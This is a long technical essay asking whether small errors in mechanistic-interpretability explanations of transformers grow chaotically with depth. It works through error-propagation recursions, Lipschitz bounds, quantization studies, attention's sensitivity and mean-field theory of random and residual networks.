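# Do small layer updates and readable intermediate predictions rule out chaos across the depth of a neural network?

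## The argument and the concepts it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output by finding the internal variables and steps that produce it. Much of its current work concerns the transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of 6 to about 100 layers, and each layer works on the output of the earlier ones. Researchers usually explain such a network piece by piece, and each explanation is only approximately right. So it matters a good deal how a small error changes as it passes through the rest of the network.

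The sceptic answers that the rest of the network may amplify the mistake. Layers are nonlinear functions applied one after another, so a layer that receives a slightly wrong input can produce an output that is further off. Suppose each layer enlarges an error by a factor of 1.2. After 40 layers the error is about 1,470 times as large, and an explanation that was 99 percent accurate at the first layer is worthless by the last. Exponential growth of small differences is characteristic of chaos, and chaotic systems can't be predicted in detail even when every rule is known. On this view, excellent explanations of the individual layers could still be useless for explaining the whole network.

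The reply starts from the architecture, in which each transformer layer adds an update to a running vector instead of replacing it. The update is often small compared with the vector. One can also read a sensible guess at the next word from a layer partway through the network. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist did this with a method called the logit lens and found that GPT's intermediate guesses make intuitive sense and gradually converge to the final one. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) describes the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that a prediction forms in the running vector and each block nudges it toward lower loss. That looks like a smooth computation. If each layer multiplies an error by 1.02 and not 1.2, a 1 percent error at the bottom of 40 layers grows to only about 2.2 percent at the top.

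The argument therefore depends heavily on the amplification factor, which is the size of a disturbance after a layer divided by its size before. Neither of the reply's two observations measures it. An update can be small for every input and still change steeply when its input changes. A readable guess at layer 20 comes from a run with no introduced error, so it doesn't show how much an error would grow.

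### What a transformer computes

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes the work of one layer as

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

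where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at all positions after $\ell$ layers and $f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$ is the layer update.

$f$ has two components, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions. Each position takes a weighted average of vectors computed from itself and the positions before it, with weights that depend on the stream's contents. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. A normalisation step rescales the stream to a standard size before each component receives it. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

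The final vector is the starting vector plus all the updates, but errors need not simply add up too. Each $f^{\ell}$ takes as its input everything that the earlier layers wrote, so changing the third update generally changes every later one as well. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt warns against this sort of inference from the additive formula. He finds additive updates interesting, but argues that they do not make the stream linear with respect to anything that gives significant leverage.

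The same formula also makes the network's computation seem smooth across depth. Farid points out that $x + f(x)$ has the form of one step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation, with depth as time. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) likewise treats the residual stream as a dynamical system that evolves over the layers. But the analogy is loose. Every layer has its own weights, and Farid reports that whether a trained residual network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper depends on its initialisation and on how its updates are scaled. Smoothness wouldn't rule out chaos anyway, since Edward Lorenz's three equations for convection in the atmosphere, the standard example of chaos, are smooth.

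### Chaos, on a pinball table

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from its neighbours. A second ball on a parallel path very close to the first strikes the curved edge at a slightly different point. It therefore leaves at a slightly different angle, and the two paths spread apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce widens the gap by a factor of at least $2L/R$, where $L$ is the distance between disks and $R$ is their radius, which gives 5 for these disks. At that rate, a gap the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ m, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, so a ball that should have hit a disk dead centre can miss it.

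The general law is

$$d(t) \approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

Here $d(0)$ is the initial difference, $d(t)$ is the difference after $t$ steps, and $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the growth factor per step. Differences grow if $\lambda$ is positive and die out if it is negative. For the pinball, $\lambda$ is at least $\ln 5$, or about 1.6 per bounce. The law holds only while the difference is small, because the size of the table limits how far apart two balls can get.

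*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) notes that growth alone is not quite chaos, and it calls motion chaotic when the largest exponent is positive and the motion shows no period. Repeatedly doubling a number, for example, separates any two starting values exponentially, but the result is still predictable because a 1 percent error stays a 1 percent error.

For a transformer there is a further difficulty: the definition of chaos concerns what happens in the long run, and a forward pass has no long run. It stops after a few dozen layers. Farid accordingly uses a finite-time exponent over $K$ layers,

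$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\log \sigma_{\max}\left(J_{K-1}\cdots J_0\right)$$

in which each $J$ is a layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a tiny change in the layer's input on its output, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the stretching in the most sensitive direction. "Chaos across depth" is then shorthand, by analogy, for exponential growth of small differences from layer to layer.

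A disturbance of size $\delta$ along that direction reaches size one after roughly $\log(1/\delta)/\Lambda_K$ layers. If $\delta$ is 0.001, that takes about 69 layers at an exponent of 0.1 and about 35 at 0.2. So a positive exponent does not by itself invalidate an explanation of a 40-layer model. The effect depends on the growth rate, the depth and the direction of the error, which may not be the direction the network stretches most.

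### Four quantities under one word

Researchers know a language model's starting state to the last digit, but their account of its rules is uncertain, whereas the pinball has exact rules and an uncertain starting position. People on both sides of the dispute confuse these two situations, and they also confuse two others.

| Quantity | What one compares | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of the state | One network, run from two slightly different vectors | $F(x+\delta) - F(x)$ |
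| Explanation error | A component and its explanation, given the same vector | $\hat f(x) - f(x)$ |
| Prediction gap | An intermediate prediction and the final one, in a single run | KL divergence between $p_\ell$ and $p_L$ |
| Text divergence | Two generated texts, token by token | First position at which they differ |

In the table, $F$ stands for one or more layers, $\hat f$ for the explanation of a component $f$, and $p_\ell$ for the next-token probabilities decoded after layer $\ell$. The last layer is $L$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

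Explanation error is the kind of error that the sceptic cares about. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few ideally interpretable features. The paper *what is the functional role of sae errors* writes the activation as $a = \sum_i x_i d_i + \varepsilon$, where the $d_i$ are feature directions, the $x_i$ are their strengths, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder that the features miss. *Circuit Tracing* goes further and runs the explanation in place of the original network, using a replacement model, a copy of the network in which more interpretable components replace the MLPs. If one of these components produces a slightly wrong output, later layers respond to it as they would to any other disturbance, so measurements of disturbances are relevant to the argument. The match is imperfect because an experimenter typically adds one disturbance, often in a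 random direction, whereas an explanation of many layers adds a new error at each of them, and those errors may have a pattern.

Explanation error can also go unnoticed when an explanation is tested only on prompts that the model gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and Geng (2026) examined circuits, small subnetworks that are supposed to account for a behaviour by themselves. One of their tasks was indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model has to pick which of two named people receives something. With the rest of the network's activations set to their averages, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those that it got wrong. The low agreement need not involve chaos. Zhang and Geng traced a reproducible subset of the wrong answers to specific computations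 that the circuits had left out.

The readability reply relies on the prediction gap, which involves only one run and one function. If the guess decoded at layer 20 is close to the final answer, then the model's unaltered state leads to similar guesses at both depths. This doesn't show what a slightly different state would have led to.

Text divergence develops over successive tokens rather than layers. A model generating text feeds each chosen token back in as input, so one changed token alters the input to everything after it. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) use "vertical" for the trajectory of one token through the layers and "horizontal" for the trajectory of the newest token as the text gets longer. Sensitivity along one does not establish sensitivity along the other. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that tiny perturbations early in training make otherwise identical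 runs diverge, but this concerns how networks get their weights, not errors inside a trained network.

### Who has argued what

Surprisingly few sceptics of interpretability make the chaos argument, given how natural it sounds. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue from complexity and compression. They say that a model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, and that a paragraph will leave out the dangerous edge cases. They also observe that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. They take this as a reason to study the organisation of the whole over its parts, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that small internal errors explode. Sarkar, of Microsoft Research, also argues from complexity, and expects explanation to become harder, perhaps intractable, as models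 grow larger and more complex.

A 2022 forum essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, appeals instead to computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them. Irreducibility concerns how much computation a prediction takes, whereas chaos concerns how much error a prediction can tolerate. The essay quotes the ecologist Beckage and colleagues, who say that irreducibility "does not imply that the underlying processes are stochastic or chaotic". A commenter replied that coarse predictions are still possible. Nobody can list the moves that the game-playing program AlphaZero will make without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. That seems right, and it would also hold for many chaotic systems.

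AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) covers the limits of superhuman skill, the emulation of brains and several smaller topics, but not the interpretability of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, acknowledges that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete and scale poorly, but classes these problems as open challenges and "not fundamental barriers".

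The software engineer Kyle Kingsbury, who writes as aphyr, states that machine-learning models are chaotic. He mostly means that rewording a question or reordering its sentences changes the answer, and he acknowledges in a footnote that only some of the papers he cites try to measure Lyapunov exponents. Jaca and colleagues use the tools of chaos theory and report strong sensitivity to initial conditions, though their main result concerns generated text. Within a block, they find that attention and the MLP expand disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connection counteract the expansion.

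*Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) gives the most direct statement of a chaos-based limit on interpretability, but it studies trained networks of coupled mechanical oscillators, so it is not evidence about transformers. The variables in these networks are positions and velocities, which have obvious physical meanings. After training, the measured Lyapunov exponents are positive over much of the range of damping, and the paper concludes that the path from input to output is as hard to read as in any other chaotic system. This illustrates how one can understand every variable and still be unable to follow the whole system.

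One argument against chaos comes from training. When forum commenters have called networks chaotic, others have answered that a network with extreme sensitivities would be badly conditioned and would train poorly. Bram Cohen argues similarly about inputs, saying that backpropagation, the method that works out how each weight should change, depends on networks not having sensitive dependence on initial conditions. He allows an exception for choosing a word from the candidates, as happens in text generation. Theoretical work offers some support for both sides. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) describes a chaotic phase in networks with random weights. Labatie (2018) finds that plain feedforward networks can become noise amplifiers as they deepen, and that batch normalisation together with skip connections, the "$x\,+$" in the formula above, avoids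 this.

None of these works states the exponential claim about explanations as a theorem. The closest result is a worst-case one in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020). In networks built from rectifiers, units that output zero for any negative input, the number of places where the gradient jumps can grow exponentially with depth, which makes explanations based on the gradient noisy. But this result counts jumps and doesn't give the size of an error at the output. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) addresses compounding errors more directly. It turns explanations of small models into formal guarantees of their accuracy and identifies "compounding structureless errors" as a key obstacle, meaning leftover errors with no pattern that the proof could exploit. Those models had a single layer, so the compounding was not growth across depth.

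## How an error in one layer reaches the output

Suppose someone has an approximate explanation of every layer in a transformer. They run these explanations one after another, and run the real network beside them on the same text. Both start from the same vector. At layer $\ell$ the network holds $x^\ell$ and the chain of explanations holds $\hat x^\ell$, and the next step is

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^\ell + f^\ell(x^\ell), \qquad \hat x^{\ell+1} = \hat x^\ell + \hat f^\ell(\hat x^\ell)$$

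Write $E_\ell = \hat x^\ell - x^\ell$ for the accumulated error. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and splitting the result at $f^\ell(\hat x^\ell)$, gives

$$E_{\ell+1} = E_\ell + \left[f^\ell(\hat x^\ell) - f^\ell(x^\ell)\right] + \left[\hat f^\ell(\hat x^\ell) - f^\ell(\hat x^\ell)\right]$$

The last bracket is the fresh error $r_\ell$, the part that the explanation of this layer gets wrong. The other bracket would be there even if the explanation of this layer were perfect, because it is the real layer's response to a stream that was already off. For a small error it is close to $J_\ell E_\ell$, where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the layer update, so

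$$E_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,E_\ell + r_\ell$$

The identity matrix $I$ appears because the residual stream carries the existing error forward unchanged. The sum $I + J_\ell$ is the whole layer's Jacobian, which is used to compute the finite-time Lyapunov exponent.

*ECHO* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the same recursion for a transformer spread over several GPUs that send each other 4-bit numbers, with $r$ representing the rounding errors. It also bounds what the approximation leaves out, which grows with the square of the error. The recursion is therefore reliable while the error is small but can be badly wrong when the error is larger.

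The formula evaluates $r_\ell$ at $\hat x^\ell$, the vector that has already drifted, whereas researchers often test an explanation on the real network's activations. The two tests agree if the explanation works as well on slightly drifted activations as on real ones, but this isn't guaranteed if it was fitted only to normal activations.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested a version of the recursion on trained networks. They compressed Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to 3 bits per weight, which replaces each layer with a rough copy, and measured how much new error each layer added and how much it amplified the error it received. Iterating the recursion with these numbers closely reproduced the observed error at every depth. The amplification factors came from the same runs, so this was not an independent prediction,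 but it does show that the two terms account for nearly all of the error. Beyond the early layers, most of the error at any depth came from earlier layers.

### The worst case, with 48 layers

For three layers, the recursion expands to $r_2 + (I+J_2)\,r_1 + (I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,r_0$. The error introduced at each layer is multiplied by the $I+J$ factor of every later layer, so the earliest error is multiplied by the most factors.

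A bound requires a limit on how steep each update can be. Let $K_\ell$ be a number such that moving the input of $f^\ell$ by some distance never moves its output by more than $K_\ell$ times that distance. The smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant of $f^\ell$, and it is also the largest size that the Jacobian $J_\ell$ reaches anywhere. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out, the constant of $x + f(x)$ is at most $1 + K$, and the constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of their constants. Hence

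$$\|E_L\| \le \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \|r_t\| \prod_{j=t+1}^{L-1} (1 + K_j)$$

This holds for errors of any size. *LoopQ* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for models that pass the stream through a loop several times. Its proof needs the constants to hold only on the line between the two vectors.

In a network with 48 layers and a residual stream of size 1, if each layer multiplies the error it receives by $a$ and adds a new error of 0.01, the total error at the output is $0.01\,(a^{48}-1)/(a-1)$.

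| What each layer does to the error it receives | Total error after 48 layers |
|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 5% | 0.18 |
| Leaves it alone, and fresh errors point in random directions | about 0.07 |
| Leaves it alone, and fresh errors all point the same way | 0.48 |
| Enlarges it by 5% | 1.9 |
| Enlarges it by 50% | about 6 million |

The explanations are equally good in every row. At 5 percent growth, the accumulated error exceeds the stream itself at layer 37, and at 50 percent growth it does so at layer 10. The figure of 6 million means that the explanation stopped matching the network long before the end. It is not a forecast, since the error in a real stream never gets that large.

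The growth rate also determines which layers' explanations matter most. If errors grow by 5 percent per layer, about half of the final error comes from the first 12 layers, while if they shrink by 5 percent per layer, about half comes from the last 12.

The bound is always at least 0.48 here, because $1 + K$ is never below 1. If every layer's update has the Jacobian $-0.05\,I$, each layer shrinks the error it receives by 5 percent. But $K$ is 0.05, so the bound is 1.9, while the actual error is at most 0.18. The bound is too high because $K$ measures how strongly an update responds to an error, but not whether the response increases or reduces that error.

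*NanoZK* (2026) applies the same formula to GPT-2 small. It describes a system for proving that a provider ran the model it charges for. The system replaces the model's softmax, normalisation and activation functions with lookup tables, and each of the 12 layers then adds an error of at most 0.00015. With a measured growth factor of about 1.05 per layer, the formula limits the final error to 0.0035. The measured error stayed below 0.004 and followed the predicted curve to within 5 percent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace parts of a model, but the growth factor was measured, not proven, and at that rate an error grows only 1.8 times over 12 layers, compared with 10.4 times over 48.

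Adding layers need not make the product explode. Since $1 + K \le e^K$, the product of the factors is at most $e$ raised to the sum of the $K$s. If each of the $L$ layers has $K = c/L$, that sum is $c$, and the growth stays below $e^c$ however many layers there are. With $c = 2.4$, the limit is $e^{2.4}$, or about 11.0. At 48 layers, $K$ is 0.05 and an early error grows by a factor of 10.4. At 96 layers, $K$ is 0.025 and the error grows by a factor of 10.7. If $K$ had stayed at 0.05, the 96 layers would have enlarged the error by a factor of 108.

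By this argument, the bound on the error stays finite as a network gets deeper if $K$ shrinks in proportion to $1/L$. Farid notes that several methods for stabilising training in effect scale down the updates at initialisation, which helps. But training then changes the weights, and the scaling has to be strong enough. With $K = c/\sqrt{L}$, for instance, the bound still grows roughly like $e^{c\sqrt{L}}$.

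### Why a small update can still amplify errors

It is tempting to put the size of the update in place of $K$. If a layer changes the stream by only 1 percent, surely it can't change an error by much more than that? It can. Take a stream that is a single number and the update

$$f(x) = 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The update never exceeds 0.01, but its derivative is $10\cos(1000x)$, which reaches 10, so the layer can enlarge a tiny difference by a factor of 11. Two runs that enter the layer at 0 and 0.0001 leave it about 0.0011 apart. This growth is not limited to a few points. The geometric mean of the growth factor over evenly spread values of $x$ is 5, which equals the minimum growth per bounce in the pinball example. At that rate, a difference of one millionth reaches one thousandth in four or five layers.

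A large update can also have a Jacobian of zero, as when a layer adds 5 to every input. The Jacobian is the slope of the update as a function of the input, and a function's value and slope at a point don't determine each other.

In this example, each layer can push two runs apart by at most 0.02, twice the size of its update, so the explosive growth stops when the difference reaches roughly that scale. But over 48 layers the pushes can add up to 0.96, nearly the stream's size of 1. In general, the final difference can be at most twice the combined length of all the updates. This limit doesn't help much, because a transformer's final stream consists largely of those updates.

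Transformers do link the relative size of an update to the size of its Jacobian. Each block normalises the stream before reading it, and Jaca and colleagues show that the Jacobian of this step contains a division by the size of the stream. If the stream doubles in size without changing direction, the block's output stays the same, so the update is half as large relative to the stream, and its Jacobian also halves. This gives some support to the argument from small updates, but a Jacobian that started large can still be large after it is halved. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* that the size of the update's Jacobian was between 52 and 96 percent of that of the whole layer's Jacobian, so it is not a small correction to the identity.

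### Why the bound is usually too pessimistic

A bound made by multiplying worst cases can be too large to be informative. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the size of every weight matrix in their transformers to certify a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. A 145-million-parameter model with a certified constant below 10 predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4 percent at that size, they had to let the certified constant rise to $10^{264}$. Yet the largest activation in that model was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. Activation size is only indirect evidence about sensitivity, but a network near its worst case would probably have much larger activations.

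The bound is loose partly because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. If one layer doubles horizontal errors and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite, the bound for the pair is 4, but together they leave every error unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the directions of each layer's strongest responses overlap with those to which the next layer is most sensitive about as much as chance would produce. Farid found that training makes each layer stretch disturbances more while the stretched directions of consecutive layers become less aligned. Errors can still grow when alignment is poor, because the factor by which a layer typically stretches an error in a random direction can also exceed 1.

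Fresh errors can also cancel. In the table, the total falls from 0.48 to 0.07 when the errors point in random directions, because they add up like the steps of a random walk. Xie and colleagues cancel errors deliberately. Their system measures each rounding error and subtracts it over the next few blocks, which limits the total injected error to about two rounding errors. Without the correction, a model with 56 injection points could accumulate 56 rounding errors.

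This reassurance may be of limited use for interpretability. Xie and colleagues reasonably assume that rounding errors have no preferred direction, but the errors in an explanation may be much more systematic. If an explanation misses the same feature in every layer, its errors point in similar directions and add up as they do in the 0.48 row, or worse if the network is sensitive to that feature.

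Normalisation also helps limit errors. According to Jaca and colleagues, it removes the part of an error that points along the stream, since that part changes only the stream's length, and divides the rest by the stream's size. The residual connection still carries the whole error forward, so normalisation reduces the error that the blocks receive but not the error in the stream. The exception is the last normalisation before the unembedding, which no residual connection bypasses.

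The worst case is still possible. Xie and colleagues construct a residual network that amplifies one fixed direction at every block, and show that even errors without a preferred direction grow exponentially in the square root of the number of blocks. To prove that the output error stays limited at any depth, they have to assume that trained networks don't behave like this. They cite evidence for this assumption, but the residual architecture alone doesn't guarantee that it holds.

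### Absolute and relative error

In many transformers the stream grows with depth, because every block adds to it. An error can therefore grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the stream. Suppose the error grows by 5 percent per layer and the stream by 8 percent. After 48 layers the error is 10.4 times as large and the stream 40 times as large, so the relative error has fallen to about a quarter of its original size. The relative error usually matters more, because the blocks and the unembedding all take a normalised stream as input.

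Making all the updates smaller together does not protect against rounding errors if the stream shrinks in proportion. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) analyzed this case by scaling down the matrices that write into the stream. Their worst-case bound on the relative error did not change, and experiments with GPT-2 supported this result.

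Measured relative errors are often modest. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for debugging distributed training, reports that rounding errors in transformer layers stay within a small constant times the precision of the number format. This is evidence against rapid growth in every direction, because growth of 50 percent per layer would enlarge a rounding error about 430,000 times over 32 layers.

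Zhou and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3 models kept amplifying relative error through their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or reduced it slightly, except at isolated layers where amplification peaked sharply. After 3-bit compression, the 0.6-billion-parameter model retained 31 percent of its above-chance performance and the 14-billion-parameter model retained 88 percent. Compression also introduced smaller new errors in the larger models, so weaker amplification explains only part of this gap.

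A relative error for the whole vector can mislead, though, because a few coordinates with huge values may dominate the stream's size. An error that ruins all the other coordinates then looks negligible. Zhou and colleagues tested whether various measures of relative error could tell which of two models of different size had kept more of its performance. A measure based on typical coordinates was right in 88 to 89 percent of comparisons, while one that pooled all the coordinates was right in 48 percent, no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues computed their amplification factors from pooled values.

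### Attention has no universal constant

The bound needs a finite $K$ for each layer, but for attention no single $K$ works for all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this, and the argument is easy to follow when each token's vector is a single number. If one token has the value 0, its attention scores are all 0, because each score is a product with that value. The token therefore attends equally to every token, and its output is the average of their values. If its value moves slightly away from 0, the scores separate, and they separate faster the more the other tokens differ from one another. The slope of the output contains the variance of the tokens' values.

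With three tokens at $-10$, 0 and 10, and all weights equal to 1, the slope at the middle token is 67, and with tokens at $-100$, 0 and 100 it is 6,667. The slope has no upper limit because the tokens can be any distance apart.

Attention in a standard transformer has no global Lipschitz constant, so one can't write down the bound without first specifying the inputs. Kim and colleagues point out that a finite constant does exist once the inputs are confined to a limited range. The lack of a global constant, which attention shares with the function $x^2$, isn't chaos and doesn't show that attention amplifies errors on ordinary text.

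Normalisation keeps every vector that attention receives within a radius $R$ that depends only on the model's learned parameters. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that, within this radius, the Lipschitz constant of attention for a text of $n$ tokens is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$, and that for realistic lengths no bound growing more slowly with $n$ would hold. The factor multiplying $\sqrt{n}$ depends on the weights and on $R$, and it can be large. Normalisation is itself very sensitive when the residual stream is close to zero, because it divides by the stream's size.

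Castin and colleagues also measured the slope of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles. The slope grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ on this text, and like $\sqrt{n}$ on inputs they built to be as bad as possible. If these rates continued, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the slope by about 3 on real text and by 10 on the constructed inputs. In the pretrained GPT-2, however, the slope could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ on real text. They suspect that its normalised vectors get larger in longer passages, so that $R$ was changing along with $n$.

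## Theory of random networks, with and without skip connections

The bound in the previous section assumes the worst case at every layer. For networks with random weights, one can instead calculate how much a small difference typically grows. Networks have random weights before training, and the calculation also predicts whether training will work, so it is the strongest basis for the claim that chaotic networks do not train.

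### Two inputs in a very wide network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues made this calculation, known as mean-field theory, in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. Their networks are plain ones, in which each layer replaces its input:

$$h^\ell = W^\ell \phi(h^{\ell-1}) + b^\ell$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between $-1$ and 1. The weights are independent random numbers with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in a layer, and the biases $b$ have variance $\sigma_b^2$.

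Each neuron's input is a sum of many random terms, so in a very wide layer the inputs follow a bell curve, and one number, their variance $q$, describes the whole layer. It changes from layer to layer as

$$q^\ell = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi\left(\sqrt{q^{\ell-1}}\,z\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In tanh networks $q$ settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers.

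Now send two inputs through the same network and track the correlation $c$ between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A similar formula gives each layer's $c$ from the previous one. The value $c = 1$ is always a fixed point, because identical inputs stay identical. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the formula at that point:

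$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi'\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right]$$

If $\chi$ is below 1, the two inputs become more alike at every layer, and the network is in the ordered phase. If $\chi$ is above 1, they separate, and the network is in the chaotic phase. The boundary at $\chi = 1$ is the edge of chaos. Poole and colleagues show that $\chi$ is also the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small random disturbance, so the length itself is typically multiplied by $\sqrt{\chi}$.

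A tanh network with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 2.41$ has $q^* = 1$, because the average of $\tanh^2 z$ is 0.394 and $2.41 \times 0.394 + 0.05 \approx 1$. The average squared slope of tanh is then 0.464, so $\chi = 2.41 \times 0.464 = 1.12$. This network is chaotic, and a small disturbance grows by about 5.8 percent per layer. The table compares it with two networks that have smaller weights.

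| $\sigma_w^2$ | $\chi$ | Small disturbance after 48 layers | Final correlation of two inputs | Greatest trainable depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.83 | shrinks to 1% of its size | 1 | about 32 layers |
| 1.76 | 1.00 | keeps its size | 1 | no limit |
| 2.41 | 1.12 | grows 15-fold | 0.49 | about 76 layers |

In the chaotic network, the difference between two inputs stops growing once it is large. Almost any pair, however similar or different at the start, ends up with a correlation of about 0.49.

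Poole and colleagues call this transient chaos, since the network ends after a finite number of layers. They also consider a smooth curve of inputs instead of a pair. In the chaotic phase, the total curvature of the curve's image grows exponentially with depth but not with width. They prove that a shallow network would need an enormous number of neurons to compute such functions, so the sensitivity also gives deep random networks an advantage.

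### Do chaotic networks train?

In the ordered phase, a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7 look the same by the last layer, so the network can't learn to tell them apart. In the chaotic phase, two nearly identical 3s end up no more alike than any other pair. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) quantifies this with a depth scale $\xi$, the number of layers over which the correlation's distance from its final value falls by a factor of $e$. In the ordered phase $\xi = -1/\ln\chi$, which is 5.3 layers for the first network in the table, and at the edge of chaos $\xi$ is infinite.

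Each layer also multiplies the squared size of the training gradients by $\chi$ as they pass backwards through the network, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this in random networks of 240 layers. They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$, though they don't know why the factor is 6.

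The last column of the table applies this rule. At 48 layers, the chaotic network is trainable and the ordered one is not, which counts against the claim that chaotic networks don't train. The rule limits how far a network of a given depth can be from the edge of chaos, on either side, and still be trainable. It allows substantial growth. At 76 layers, its greatest trainable depth, the chaotic network would enlarge a small disturbance about 70-fold. Trainability is evidence against much faster growth, because $\xi$ gets shorter as the weights increase.

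Schoenholz and colleagues also studied dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout adds a new random error at every layer, somewhat as an imperfect explanation does. Two runs on the same input no longer stay identical when they switch off different neurons, so $c = 1$ is no longer a fixed point and the sharp edge of chaos disappears. Switching off 1 percent of neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

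Each layer of an ordered network can still add new errors, but they accumulate only up to a limit. If each layer adds a random error of size $r$ and $\chi$ is 0.83, the total error levels off at $r/\sqrt{1-\chi}$, or about $2.4\,r$, however deep the network is.

### Adding skip connections

Transformers add each layer's output to the stream, which changes the calculation a lot. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analyzed random networks with such skip connections. For tanh, the correlation between two inputs still approaches a fixed value, but the gap shrinks as a power of the depth rather than exponentially. At practical depths the correlation is still well away from its final value, so they describe these networks as hovering over the edge of chaos.

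Each tanh layer adds a random vector of limited size, so the variance of the stream grows in proportion to depth. Later layers therefore receive larger inputs, which push more of their neurons into the flat parts of tanh, where a disturbance has little effect. At layer $\ell$ the squared disturbance grows by a factor of about $1 + k/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $k$ is a constant. Over $L$ layers these factors multiply to roughly $e^{2k\sqrt{L}}$, whereas the same factor at every layer would give about $e^{kL}$.

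This kind of growth can still be substantial. Suppose that both weight matrices in each layer have $\sigma^2 = 1$, there are no biases, and the stream starts with a variance of 1. Under the recursion, a small disturbance grows about 34-fold over 48 layers and the stream grows about sixfold, so the relative error grows between five- and sixfold. The next 48 layers enlarge the disturbance only about fivefold, whereas exponential growth would have enlarged it another 34-fold.

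How fast gradients grow with depth depends on the nonlinearity. Yang and Schoenholz find that they grow as $e^{\sqrt{L}}$, up to constants in the exponent, for tanh, and only polynomially for functions that equal $x^\alpha$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, with $\alpha$ below 1. For ReLU, which is the case $\alpha = 1$, the gradient with respect to the activations still grows exponentially. ReLU never saturates, so later layers respond as strongly as early ones.

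With the same weights as before, each ReLU layer multiplies a squared disturbance by 1.5 on average, so the disturbance itself grows exponentially, about 17,000-fold over 48 layers. Without biases, however, the stream grows by the same factor, so the typical relative error doesn't grow.

These calculations assume fully connected layers without normalisation, and updates whose scale doesn't depend on the depth of the network. Many designs make the updates smaller in deeper networks. If every update in a network of $L$ layers is divided by $\sqrt{L}$, a random layer that would have multiplied the squared disturbance by $1 + g$ multiplies it by $1 + g/L$. Across the whole network, the squared disturbance then grows by a factor of less than $e^g$, whatever the depth. The worst-case bound for the same scaling kept increasing with depth because it assumed that every layer reinforces the disturbance,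 whereas random updates are just as likely to oppose it.

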